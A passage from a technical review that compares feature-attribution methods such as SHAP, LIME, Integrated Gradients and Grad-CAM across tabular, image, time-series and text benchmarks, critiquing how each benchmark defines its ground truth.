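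Besides the artificial data, OpenXAI includes seven real datasets with between 768 and 102,209 cases. Four concern credit or income (German Credit, HELOC, Give Me Some Credit and Adult Income), two concern health (Pima diabetes and Framingham heart disease), and one concerns criminal defendants (COMPAS). For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They explained the models' predictions for up to 1,000 test cases with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, LIME, SHAP and random scores.

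The evaluation used eleven measures. Six of them, including feature agreement, rank agreement and rank correlation, compare an attribution with the ground truth. Two are prediction gaps, which measure how much the model's prediction changes after adding noise to important features (PGI) or unimportant features (PGU). The other three measure stability.

### Results on home-equity loans

The HELOC data contain 23 features from the credit reports of homeowners who applied for a credit line, and the models predict whether they will repay it. The first three columns of scores are for the logistic regression.

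| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Rank correlation | PGI, logistic regression | PGI, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Integrated Gradients (OpenXAI's version) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.946 | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.291 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
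| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.291 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.042 |

The logistic regression results are similar on PGU, where lower is better. The first four methods score 0.073, while gradient × input and SHAP score 0.096 and random attributions score 0.098.

Agarwal and colleagues misdescribe the feature agreement figures as averages over every possible length k of the list of top features. With such averages, random scores would reach about 0.52 on HELOC. They actually reach 0.149, which fits an average over k from 1 to 6, and the random results on most of the other datasets also fit lists covering the top quarter of the features. SHAP's 0.195 is therefore slightly above chance for short lists.

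### Why SHAP scores so low

These results do not show that SHAP failed, because the ground truth is the coefficients, while SHAP measures contributions. As in the earlier linear example, the two can rank features differently even when both are correct.

Gradient × input also reports contributions, and its scores are almost the same as SHAP's. Feature agreement is symmetric, so if the benchmark treated gradient × input's contributions as correct, the result would reverse, with gradient × input scoring 1.000 and the gradient 0.205.

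Integrated Gradients normally reports contributions too, but OpenXAI's version returns average slopes (the appendix lists "multiply_by_inputs" as false), so its feature agreement is 1.000. In a logistic regression, the slopes at any point are the coefficients times a common factor, and averaging them along a path preserves their order and signs. The standard version with a baseline of zero would rank the features exactly as gradient × input does, and its feature agreement would fall to 0.205.

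PGI cannot independently confirm the ranking. It favours slopes too, because the researchers rescale every feature to between 0 and 1 and add noise of the same size to each.

The comparison is still informative about LIME, because here LIME samples close to the input and so estimates slopes. It often ranks a feature in the wrong position (its rank agreement is 0.682), although its PGI is as high as the gradient's. A lender using LIME to find the features with the steepest effects would usually get the right group, but could not rely on their exact order.

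SHAP and gradient × input do not always have the lowest PGI. For the neural network on German Credit, they score 0.063 and 0.065, while the gradient and LIME both score 0.056. On Adult Income, SHAP's PGI for the neural network is 0.068, almost the same as the 0.069 for random scores. The paper does not explain the reversal on German Credit, which differs from the other datasets in that its 20 features become 60 columns when each category gets its own column.

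### Stability scores and gaps between groups

OpenXAI reports stability on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. For logistic regression on the HELOC dataset, relative output stability is −0.42 for Integrated Gradients, 1.89 for the gradient and 3.64 for gradient × input. SHAP, SmoothGrad and LIME score between 12.0 and 12.8, not far from the 14.1 for random attributions.

The poor results for these three methods probably reflect their random sampling. The test adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00001 to each input, then divides the change in the attribution by the change in the input or output. If sampling noise changes the scores by 1% while the input changes by 0.001%, the ratio is 1,000, even if the method would give nearly identical scores with unlimited samples. SmoothGrad's result is particularly hard to explain otherwise, because SmoothGrad averages the slopes of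 a very smooth model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues had found it the most stable method on average by two similar measures.

Near-zero attributions can also distort the scores. For the neural network on the artificial data, SmoothGrad's relative input stability is 31.3, worse than the 11.6 for random attributions. A network that is almost certain of its answer has slopes close to zero, so dividing a small change in them by their size can give a very large score. This may have happened here.

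Agarwal and colleagues compared the average PGU for men and women on German Credit and Adult Income to look for unequal quality. They found gaps for several methods, most notably gradient × input and SHAP on Adult Income.

But a gap in PGU can come from the model instead of the attribution method. The slopes of a logistic regression are its coefficients times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. If p is 0.3 for a typical man and 0.1 for a typical woman, this factor is 0.21 for him and 0.09 for her. The same noise then changes his prediction more than twice as much as hers, so PGU differs between the groups even if every attribution is perfect. Methods with a high PGU overall also tend to have larger gaps. Comparing each group's result with the result of random scores in the same group would separate these effects from a real difference in quality.

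### Contributions as the correct answer

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested methods against contributions instead of coefficients. It used three artificial tasks, each with 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. Each class has a formula, and a case's label is the class whose formula gives the highest value after random noise is added. The formulas are weighted sums in the linear task, include curves such as sin(x₀) + x₁² in the sparse task, and include products such as x₀x₁ + x₂ in the interaction task. In every task, at least 14 of the 20 features are irrelevant to the labels.

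The table shows the average rank correlation with the correct scores, over four random seeds with a new dataset and neural network each time.

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

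AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method. It filters the gradient to keep the directions in which the network's output commonly varies across the training data, then multiplies the result by the distance from the average input. It has the highest rank correlation on all three tasks and gives the least credit to irrelevant features. LIME is slightly better at finding the top features on the linear task, and SHAP practically ties with AGOP-IxG at finding them on the sparse task.

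Low values in this table are less bad than they look, because the highest achievable rank correlation is well below 1. The irrelevant features all have a correct score of exactly zero, but a method will usually give them slightly different scores. On the linear task, which has five relevant features, this limits the rank correlation to about 0.76. A method that ranked those five above the rest but in random order would still average 0.74, so the figures mostly measure how well a method separates relevant features from irrelevant ones. If the correct scores on the other tasks come from the formula for the predicted class, which has two to four features, the maximum there is between 0.52 and 0.70.

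The choice of correct scores also matters on the two nonlinear tasks, where Katakam calculates them by multiplying each feature by the slope of the label formula. For sin(x₀) + x₁² at x₀ = 2 and x₁ = 0.9, slope times input gives absolute values of 0.83 and 1.62, so x₁ ranks first. SHAP with a baseline of zero gives 0.91 and 0.81, so x₀ ranks first. The benchmark would count SHAP's order as wrong, although SHAP correctly divides the change from the baseline between the two features. AGOP-IxG and plain gradient × input both belong to the same family as these correct scores, but plain gradient × input does much worse, so belonging to that family cannot fully explain AGOP-IxG's success.

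The filter is a more likely reason, and it raises a problem with the ground truth. On the sparse and interaction tasks, the networks match every training label but only about 85% of test labels. Added noise made some of the training labels wrong, so the networks must have memorised those labels, possibly using irrelevant features. An attribution that credits those features may describe the network accurately. Katakam scores only correctly classified cases, but a correct answer does not prove that the network followed the label formula.

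### A near-tie on real data

Katakam used ROAR on two real datasets, Adult Income and a set of credit-card defaults. He averaged each method's scores into one ranking, replaced the top 5 to 50% of features with their averages, and trained new networks. A smaller area under the accuracy curve means the method found more important features.

The areas ranged from 0.394 to 0.401 on Adult Income and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit-card data. On Adult Income, Integrated Gradients came first and AGOP-IxG came last. LIME came first on the credit-card data. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features.

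The results support a weaker conclusion because he did not test random scores. If removing features had no effect, the areas would be about 0.408 and 0.387. Even the best method reduced them by only about 3%, so the test could show only small differences between methods. Both datasets may contain so much overlapping information that removing almost any group of features barely affects a retrained network's performance.

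### Taking the ground truth from the trained model

The ground truth can instead come from the model's response to changes. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, criticise earlier tabular benchmarks for defining importance independently of the model or for the whole dataset at once. They generate data in which they can remove a part of the input without creating an unnatural case, and define its importance as

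gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

This ensures that the correct answer is about the model and the particular input. They tested nine methods on tables, time series and black-and-white images, and reported significant limitations in current methods.

However, their formula is also the definition of occlusion, so occlusion automatically gets a perfect score if it removes the same parts in the same way. SHAP loses points whenever features interact, even if its calculation is exact. When two features each suffice for a prediction, as "excellent" and "superb" do in the earlier film review, the correct importance of each would be zero under this formula.

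### Artificial data for regression

Most of these benchmarks concern classification, but XAI-Bench also covers regression, where the model predicts a quantity. Islam, Weber and colleagues built a regression benchmark from records of European flights in 2019 (*Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*). They grouped the flights into six clusters, chose 300 flights from each cluster and made 100 slightly altered copies of each chosen flight, producing 180,000 artificial flights that resemble the originals without revealing them. They then trained XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, to predict take-off delays.

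Their reference attribution starts from XGBoost's importance weight ωⱼ for each feature, which is the same for every flight. They multiply it by the feature's value and rescale the results so that they add up to the prediction ŷ:

φⱼ = ŷ · xⱼωⱼ / Σₖ xₖωₖ

Islam and colleagues report that SHAP performs well on this benchmark. The reference is a weak standard, though, because importance weights have no sign. Suppose the predicted delay is 20 + 2x₁ − 2x₂ minutes, both features equal 5 and their importance weights are equal. The prediction is 20 minutes, and the formula credits each feature with +10. But x₂ reduces the delay by 10 minutes relative to a baseline of zero. With that baseline, SHAP would correctly give x₂ −10 and receive a lower score for it.

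The researchers defend the reference partly by showing that a simpler model, which uses the same importance weights to find similar flights, makes nearly the same predictions as XGBoost. Two models can agree on predictions and still use different features, so this does not validate the attributions. They also found that multiplying the values of the five top-ranked features by factors of two to six changes XGBoost's predictions by 27.0% on average, compared with 15.9% for the five lowest-ranked. This supports the overall ranking, but is little evidence that the sign or size of a score for one flight is correct.

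### Linearity, interactions, correlation and dimension

Attribution methods are unnecessary for a linear model, because the coefficients already give both the slopes and the contributions. A method can only add sampling error or return one of these quantities when the user wants the other.

Interactions make the choice of method matter more. LIME came second on Katakam's linear task but last on his interaction task, probably because it sampled from too wide a neighbourhood. The slope of x₀x₁ with respect to x₀ is x₁, which is positive for some cases and negative for others. If LIME's samples spread over the whole dataset, these slopes cancel and the fitted line is nearly flat. OpenXAI keeps LIME's samples close to the input, and in that benchmark LIME's PGI also matches the gradient's on the HELOC neural network. LIME's weakness on interactions may therefore depend on its settings.

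SHAP did best among the established methods on the interaction task. It beat gradient × input even though the correct scores were also slopes multiplied by inputs, so the way those scores were defined cannot explain SHAP's lead. But Katakam tested only one network design, and decision trees may give different results.

Correlation between features lowers the scores of most methods. In XAI-Bench, with a linear label formula and independent features, most methods score above 0.9 on faithfulness. LIME's score falls by up to about 90% when the correlation reaches 0.99, while MAPLE's stays fairly steady on two of the nonlinear formulas. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) reran XAI-Bench with five methods and found that correlation affected attribution quality more than the choice of method did. MAPLE outperformed the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high.

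One real cause is that SHAP and LIME usually change features independently, which creates out-of-distribution inputs when the features are highly correlated.

But part of the fall may come from the faithfulness test. With five features and a correlation of 0.99, replacing one feature with its expected value given the other four typically moves it by only 0.11 standard deviations, compared with a full standard deviation when the features are independent. At the higher correlation, the size of the move is also almost unrelated to how far the feature is from its average. A method that correctly reports contributions relative to the average case would therefore score lower as correlation rises. Running the test with missing features drawn independently would show how much of the fall remains.

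The number of features is the first limit on exact calculation. Alkhonini and Fkih found exact methods infeasible beyond ten features. They also report that attribution quality falls as features are added, especially for LIME, which then has to estimate more coefficients from its samples.

OpenXAI's results for logistic regression do not show such a steady decline. LIME's feature agreement is 0.999 on COMPAS (7 features), 0.822 on the artificial data (20 features) and 0.971 on German Credit (60 columns). Its errors there may depend less on the number of features than on how close their coefficients are, since a small error can switch the order of two features only if they are nearly equal in importance.

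## Which methods do well on images and time series?

No attribution method comes first on every image benchmark. Two of the most popular, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, rank in a different order from one benchmark to the next. Grad-CAM tends to do better on benchmarks that score large regions, such as a whole dog, and Integrated Gradients on those that score small details. There is much less evidence on time series, and most of it comes from one study.

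### Comparing two networks on the same image

Photographs come with no record of which pixels a network used, so Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, asked only whether a feature matters more to one network than to another. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images, each with one of ten kinds of object (such as a dog or a backpack) pasted into one of ten kinds of scene (such as a bedroom). They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Without the objects, the first network could only guess, while the second was still about 95% accurate. A good method should therefore rate the object as more important to the first network.

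BAM has three scores.

| Score | Comparison | What a good method does |
|---|---|---|
| Model contrast | object network and scene network, same image | gives the object more credit in the object network |
| Input dependence | scene network, with and without the object | gives the object less credit than the scenery it covers |
| Input independence | any network, with and without a patch that barely changes its outputs | changes the credit of that area by less than 10% |

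Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. The plain gradient had low model contrast but did well on the other two. On input independence, most other methods failed for more than 80% of images. Yang and Kim suspect that methods which depend directly on pixel values, such as gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, assign importance to a visible patch even when it has no effect on the model's output.

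Some of those failures may be correct attributions, because Yang and Kim counted only positive scores. If a patch changes the contributions of two pixels from +1 and −1 to +5 and −5, the output stays the same but the positive credit rises fivefold, so a method that reported both contributions exactly would fail.

In another experiment, Yang and Kim varied how useful a dog was for recognising a scene. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs, deleting the dog cut accuracy on those scenes from 97% to 78%. When all ten kinds of scene contained dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog fell as it became less useful, while those of the other pixel-based methods changed much less.

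### Removing parts from artificial birds

*FunnyBirds* (2023) measures how much each part of an image matters to a single network. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth rendered 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They could then render the same bird without one part, such as its beak, and measure how far the network's score for that species fell. So that such images would not be out of distribution, they also removed random parts from half of the training images and counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as correct.

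Their correctness score is the rank correlation between these falls and the credit a method gives each part, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation. They average it with two other scores, completeness and contrastivity. Completeness is high if an explanation highlights enough parts to identify the bird and leaves out irrelevant ones. Contrastivity is high if the explanation for each of two other species highlights the parts that the bird shares with that species.

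The table shows correctness followed by the overall average. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. Attention rollout traces the attention weights back through the transformer's layers to the patches. Chefer LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards from the output to the input.

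| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.59 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Chefer LRP | – | – | 0.74 / 0.86 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.76 / 0.52 |

Integrated Gradients has the best average score of the methods that run on all three networks, but its correctness is modest. On ResNet-50, its correctness score of 0.59 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.18, and the other three methods scored lower. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods often find the important areas but do not reliably show how important each one is.

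LIME's overall average, about 0.3 on every network, is misleading. The researchers turned its output into a map of important and unimportant pixels, then gave it zero on the two scores that need graded importance, even though LIME does produce graded coefficients. Its completeness (0.86 to 0.91) was close to that of Integrated Gradients. Attention rollout's zero for contrastivity is fairer, because the method gives the same map whichever species the user asks about.

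The correct importances are also measured by removing one part at a time, so they can understate the importance of parts that can substitute for each other. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because most attributions score each feature separately anyway.

### Silhouettes and outlines

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply the FunnyBirds approach to other kinds of data. They first reduce each bird to a silhouette, which leaves 47 distinguishable species. For time series, they trace the silhouette's outline and record each point's distance from the centre, producing a series of up to 1,251 steps. To measure how much the tail matters, they delete it from the image, trace the outline again and compare the model's outputs. They also use a table with three features and lower each by one small step.

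Their main measure, SIM, is the overlap between the method's importances e and the correct ones g, treated as distributions:

SIM = Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ)

A perfect match scores 1. For images and time series, there is also an AUC, which measures how well a method separates relevant locations from random ones, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives both measures for all nine methods. T-SHAP adapts SHAP to time series and has two ways of choosing segments. LORE fits a decision tree to artificial cases near the input.

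| Method | Silhouettes, SIM | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, SIM | Time series, AUC | Three-feature table, SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
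| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

On silhouettes, LIME has the worst SIM and the best AUC. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole image segments, produced by software that separates the bird from the background, so they gave the background little credit. Giving the background little credit raises the AUC even if a method divides the credit wrongly among the bird's parts.

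The SIM results for silhouettes look unreliable. Integrated Gradients has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.43, which is possible on a scale from 0 to 1 only if most images score close to 0 or close to 1. About a third of its maps would then match the correct map almost perfectly, and its AUC should be well above 0.51. Blank maps or their scaling may have distorted SIM, so the small lead of the gradient-based methods is weak evidence that they are better. The standard deviation printed for KernelSHAP's SIM, 1.210, is impossible on this scale and is probably a misprint.

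Deleting parts of a silhouette can also create unnatural images. The researchers deleted parts by setting their pixels to black, so deleting a wing that overlaps the bird's body leaves a hole where the body should show.

### Does it matter that the time-series model is weak?

The time-series model has an F₁ score of only 0.63, compared with 0.89 for the silhouette model and 0.98 for the tabular one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the lower score does not matter, because they take the correct importances from the model's behaviour, not from the true labels. They are right that a wrong prediction can still have a correct attribution. The model has also learned a great deal, since guessing among 47 species would score about 0.02.

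Still, the low score makes it harder to apply the ranking to better models, which may use other parts of the outline. When a model has low confidence in its answer, removing a part may also change the output so little that small errors alter the order of importance.

A more serious problem is that removing a part can shift the rest of the series. Keeping the same centre point makes the distances comparable, but it doesn't keep each step at the same place on the bird, although the researchers say it does. If a tail takes up 200 steps and the outline without it crosses the gap in 50, every later step moves 150 places earlier. The output may change partly because of this shift, but the benchmark would attribute the whole change to the tail.

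RISE did best on time series, possibly because it hid whole stretches of the outline. KernelSHAP treated every step as a separate feature and did by far the worst. Its SIM of 0.007 is roughly what a method would get by crediting only ten of the 1,251 steps. T-SHAP scored 0.424 with windows covering a tenth of the series, so KernelSHAP's low score may be due more to the size of its features than to SHAP itself. But feature size cannot be the whole explanation, because LIME also varied single steps and came second.

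### Why the gradient wins on the three-feature table

The gradient scores almost perfectly on the table because of the choice of ground truth. Each feature runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and its correct importance is the change in output when it falls by one step, which is almost exactly its gradient times 0.01.

The model learned to answer yes when

½ sin(πx₁/2) + ¼ sin(πx₂/2) + ⅛ sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

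Suppose its output followed this sum and the input were (1, ½, ½). Relative to a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes 65% of the sum. But the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by 0.01 barely changes the output, and the benchmark gives x₁ almost no importance. Integrated Gradients would lose points for correctly reporting the 65%. OpenXAI's comparison with a model's coefficients likewise favours methods that report slopes over those that report contributions.

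### A planted trigger as the known cause

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses networks with a backdoor. These networks classify ordinary images normally but predict a fixed target class whenever the image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. If two images differ only in the trigger, and the network classifies them differently, the trigger must be the cause.

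The BackX benchmark takes an image containing the trigger and replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest with the same pixels from the clean version. If the method has found the trigger, the network returns to its prediction for the clean image. Using clean pixels keeps the image closer to the training data than grey squares would. BackX also measures how much of the trigger the highest-ranked pixels cover.

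The researchers tested nine methods on traffic signs and two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Gradient-based methods such as SmoothGrad, along with Integrated Gradients and its variants, generally beat Grad-CAM and the similar FullGrad. Gradient-based methods did best on CIFAR-10, while Integrated Gradients and its variants did best on traffic signs and were more consistent across the datasets. The researchers left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which they regard as unreliable and slow.

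Hand-built networks provide an even more detailed ground truth. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev, 2023) sets a convolutional network's weights by hand so that it recognises small patterns and classifies an image by which patterns appear where. Integrated Gradients scored 0.94 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, gradient × input 0.90, SmoothGrad 0.67, Grad-CAM 0.46, RISE and KernelSHAP 0.44, and LIME 0.41. The correct attribution multiplies weights by pixel values, which partly explains why Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did so well.

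On the same images, RISE tied for first place on the deletion test and came close to first on the insertion test. But only 20% of its highest-ranked pixels were truly relevant, the lowest share of all 14 methods.

Brandt and colleagues also found two errors that a single average would hide. Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a pattern even when only the copy in one position counted, and no method fully explained a class defined by the absence of a pattern. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented at ICPR in August 2026, extends the approach to a hand-built vision transformer. It reports the same two errors, along with wrong explanations of nonlinear relationships and unequal accuracy between pixels that count for a class and pixels that count against it.

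### Signs, raw scores and probabilities

A method's rank can also depend on whether the test uses its signed scores or their absolute values. BackX compared the two and found that gradient-based methods located the trigger better with absolute values, while the choice made little difference for Grad-CAM. One likely reason is that a gradient is negative wherever brightening a pixel would lower the output. The pixels of a dark trigger can therefore have large negative scores and fall to the bottom of a signed ranking, even though they caused the prediction.

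However, taking absolute values lowered the contrastivity of Integrated Gradients in FunnyBirds from 0.91 to 0.74 on the vision transformer, and by smaller amounts on the other two networks. Absolute values show the size of a part's effect but not whether the part counts for or against a species.

Researchers must also choose whether to explain the network's raw score for a class or its probability. Suppose a network chooses between cat and dog, feature x₁ adds 3 to both raw scores, and feature x₂ adds 1 to the cat score only. An explanation of the raw cat score ranks x₁ first. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so an explanation of the probability gives x₁ no credit. In BackX, Grad-CAM and FullGrad did better with probabilities, while Integrated Gradients and its variants did better with raw scores.

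Yang and colleagues then gave each family of methods the settings that had worked best for it. This is fairer than using the same settings for all of them, but they chose the settings on the same benchmark and datasets they used for the final ranking, so the methods may not do as well on other data.

### Five measures on the same attributions

Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, a benchmark from 2023, applied five measures to the same attributions for 5,000 ImageNet photographs and nine networks:

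- MoRF is the average fall in output as the highest-ranked features disappear first.
- ABPC is the gap between the output when the lowest-ranked features disappear first and the output when the highest-ranked do.
- Infidelity compares predicted with actual changes in output.
- PScore is the similarity to the average attribution across several networks.
- SynScore checks whether a method finds a planted patch that determines the label.

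The table shows the results for ResNet-50. Lower is better for infidelity only.

| Method | MoRF | ABPC | PScore | Infidelity | SynScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

Random scores do almost as well as Grad-CAM on MoRF, probably because masking many pixels disrupts the network's prediction regardless of which pixels are masked. ABPC largely cancels this effect by comparing two orders of removal. PScore doesn't really measure faithfulness, because if one network relies on a feature that the others don't use, a correct attribution for it will differ from the average and score badly.

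To get an overall ranking, Li and colleagues standardise each measure within a network and add up the results. Grad-CAM comes first on ResNet-50, with a total of 1.2. But standardising turns tiny differences into large ones, so Grad-CAM's lead of 0.001 on SynScore adds about 1.2 to its total. Without SynScore, the totals calculated from the table would be about 0.5 for SmoothGrad, about 0 for Grad-CAM and about −0.5 for Integrated Gradients.

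BT had the highest total on each of the four vision transformers. It was designed for transformers, and three of the benchmark's authors had helped develop it. Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad on four of the five convolutional networks but on only one of the vision transformers. M4 also covers film reviews, using five language models. SmoothGrad came last on all five models, while LIME and Integrated Gradients each came first on two. Li and colleagues note that LIME has an advantage on removal tests because its own procedure is similar.

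### Do rankings carry over to vision transformers?

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven networks from the vision-transformer family. They first ranked the methods by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35 between networks, and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the transformer EfficientViT-B2.

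Grad-CAM's top pixel was in the box for 98% of images on ResNet-50, 93% on ViT-B/16 and 100% on the transformer Swin-B. On EfficientViT-B2 it was in the box for 55%, less than the 61% for a random point. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention. The researchers argue that every position in its last layer draws on the whole image, so Grad-CAM's map no longer shows where the information came from. This layer is as fine-grained as Swin-B's, which rules out a coarser map as the cause. However, the networks also differ in size, and the study does not separate the effect of size from that of design.

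The box is an easy target because it covers more than half of the average image. The researchers therefore also measured the share of each attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline. Random scores would put 18% there. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from 100% to 51%, and no method exceeded 60% on any network. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under noise, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

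Both measures are closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, since a network may rely on the background.

Nishankar and colleagues also tried faithfulness correlation, which barely separated the methods. This may be partly because they changed only 224 of about 50,000 pixels at a time and used 20 repeats per image, too few for a precise correlation. *HiLRP* (2026), which introduces a new method for vision transformers, reports tests with 14 methods and 10 architectures. It finds that faithfulness correlation is indistinguishable from noise wherever it is defined, and that no earlier method is reliable on every family of vision transformers.

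How well attention rollout compares with other methods can depend heavily on the test images. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of each image one at a time and scored methods by a difference like ABPC. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, a version of LRP 0.34 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.38. On a two-class set of photographs, rollout fell to 0.15 while the other two rose to 0.40 and 0.46. Yet in FunnyBirds, rollout was slightly ahead of Chefer LRP on correctness. Rollout gives the same map for every class, which does little harm when the image contains a single bird but could be a serious handicap when it contains objects from two classes.

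### What accounts for the reversals

The table compares Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients across the benchmarks.

| Test | Network | What it scores | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAM, input independence | ResNet-50 | a dog-sized patch | Grad-CAM |
| Nishankar and colleagues, box | ResNet-50 | a whole object | Grad-CAM |
| FunnyBirds, average | ResNet-50 | parts of a bird | Integrated Gradients |
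| M4, MoRF | ResNet-50 | highest-ranked features removed first | Integrated Gradients |
| M4, ABPC | ResNet-50 | both orders of removal | Grad-CAM |
| BackX | ResNet-18 | pixels of a trigger | Integrated Gradients, generally |
| Brandt and colleagues | hand-built | pixels of small patterns | Integrated Gradients |

The size of the scored region fits most of the pattern. Grad-CAM's coarse map can cover a dog accurately but spreads credit well beyond a beak or a small trigger. The same coarseness helped it in the stability benchmark described earlier. Architecture cannot explain the differences among the first five rows, because they all use ResNet-50.

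The two M4 rows use the same network and the same attributions, so the removal rule explains the difference between them. A test that removes the highest-ranked features first measures only whether a method finds the most important ones. A method also scores higher on ABPC if it ranks unimportant features last, which Grad-CAM may do well because its map leaves large areas of background near zero.

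Architecture matters within a single benchmark. In FunnyBirds, with the same birds and tests, Grad-CAM's average score falls from 0.86 on VGG16 to 0.69 on ResNet-50. But the effect varies across benchmarks, and in M4 Grad-CAM ranks last on VGG16 and first on ResNet-50. A good result on an architecture in one benchmark is therefore not enough reason to choose Grad-CAM for that architecture.

Benchmark results are more consistent for methods designed for transformers. Chefer LRP had the best average on the vision transformer in FunnyBirds, and BT led on all four vision transformers in M4. However, both results are for standard transformers. The toolbox for AttnLRP, a related method, has no specific rules for the kinds of attention in Swin or EfficientViT, so Nishankar and colleagues could test it only on ViT-B/16.

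## Which methods do well on text and language models?

No attribution method does best on every language model. The size of the gradient picks out planted words almost perfectly in BERT, an early transformer for text, but does little better than random scores in a grammar test on Llama 3.2, a newer model from Meta. The usual methods are also poor at showing whether an answer written by a large model came from the prompt or from the model's memory.

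### What changes when the features are tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a long list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient has a slope for each of these numbers, so researchers have to combine a token's slopes into one score. The same token can look irrelevant or important depending on how they do this. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (1, 1), with slopes of 3 and −3. The average slope is 0, and gradient × input also gives 3 − 3 = 0, but the length of the gradient vector is √18, about 4.2.

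Tokens are also discrete. A word can't be increased by 1%, and a slightly altered embedding usually matches no word, so a gradient describes the model's response to inputs that never occur. Deleting a token can leave a fragment unlike the training data, as when "film" is removed from "a good film". Some methods substitute a plausible word instead, but the new word adds its own meaning.

Generated text adds another difficulty because a model writes one token at a time, and each output token has its own attribution. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so many methods can attribute the whole answer at once. But a single attribution for the whole answer can hide that a date came from one passage and the rest of the sentence from another.

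Each generated token also depends on the output before it. If a model writes "12 × 4 = 48" and then gives 48 as its final answer, that answer may depend mostly on the intermediate step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces credit through such steps back to the prompt. On two models with eight billion parameters, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 removal tests, by 11% on average.

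### The dispute over attention

Evidence is mixed on whether attention weights work as attributions. They are an obvious candidate because they set how much each position in a transformer draws on every other. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged this use, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied by clarifying when the weights can be informative. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which recounts the exchange, adds that the weights leave out much of the network. The network multiplies each weight by a vector of content from the token, so a large weight has little effect if that vector is close to zero. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), for some language models averaged attention worked nearly as well as a method that needs more computation, but for others it did not.

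### Planted words in small classifiers

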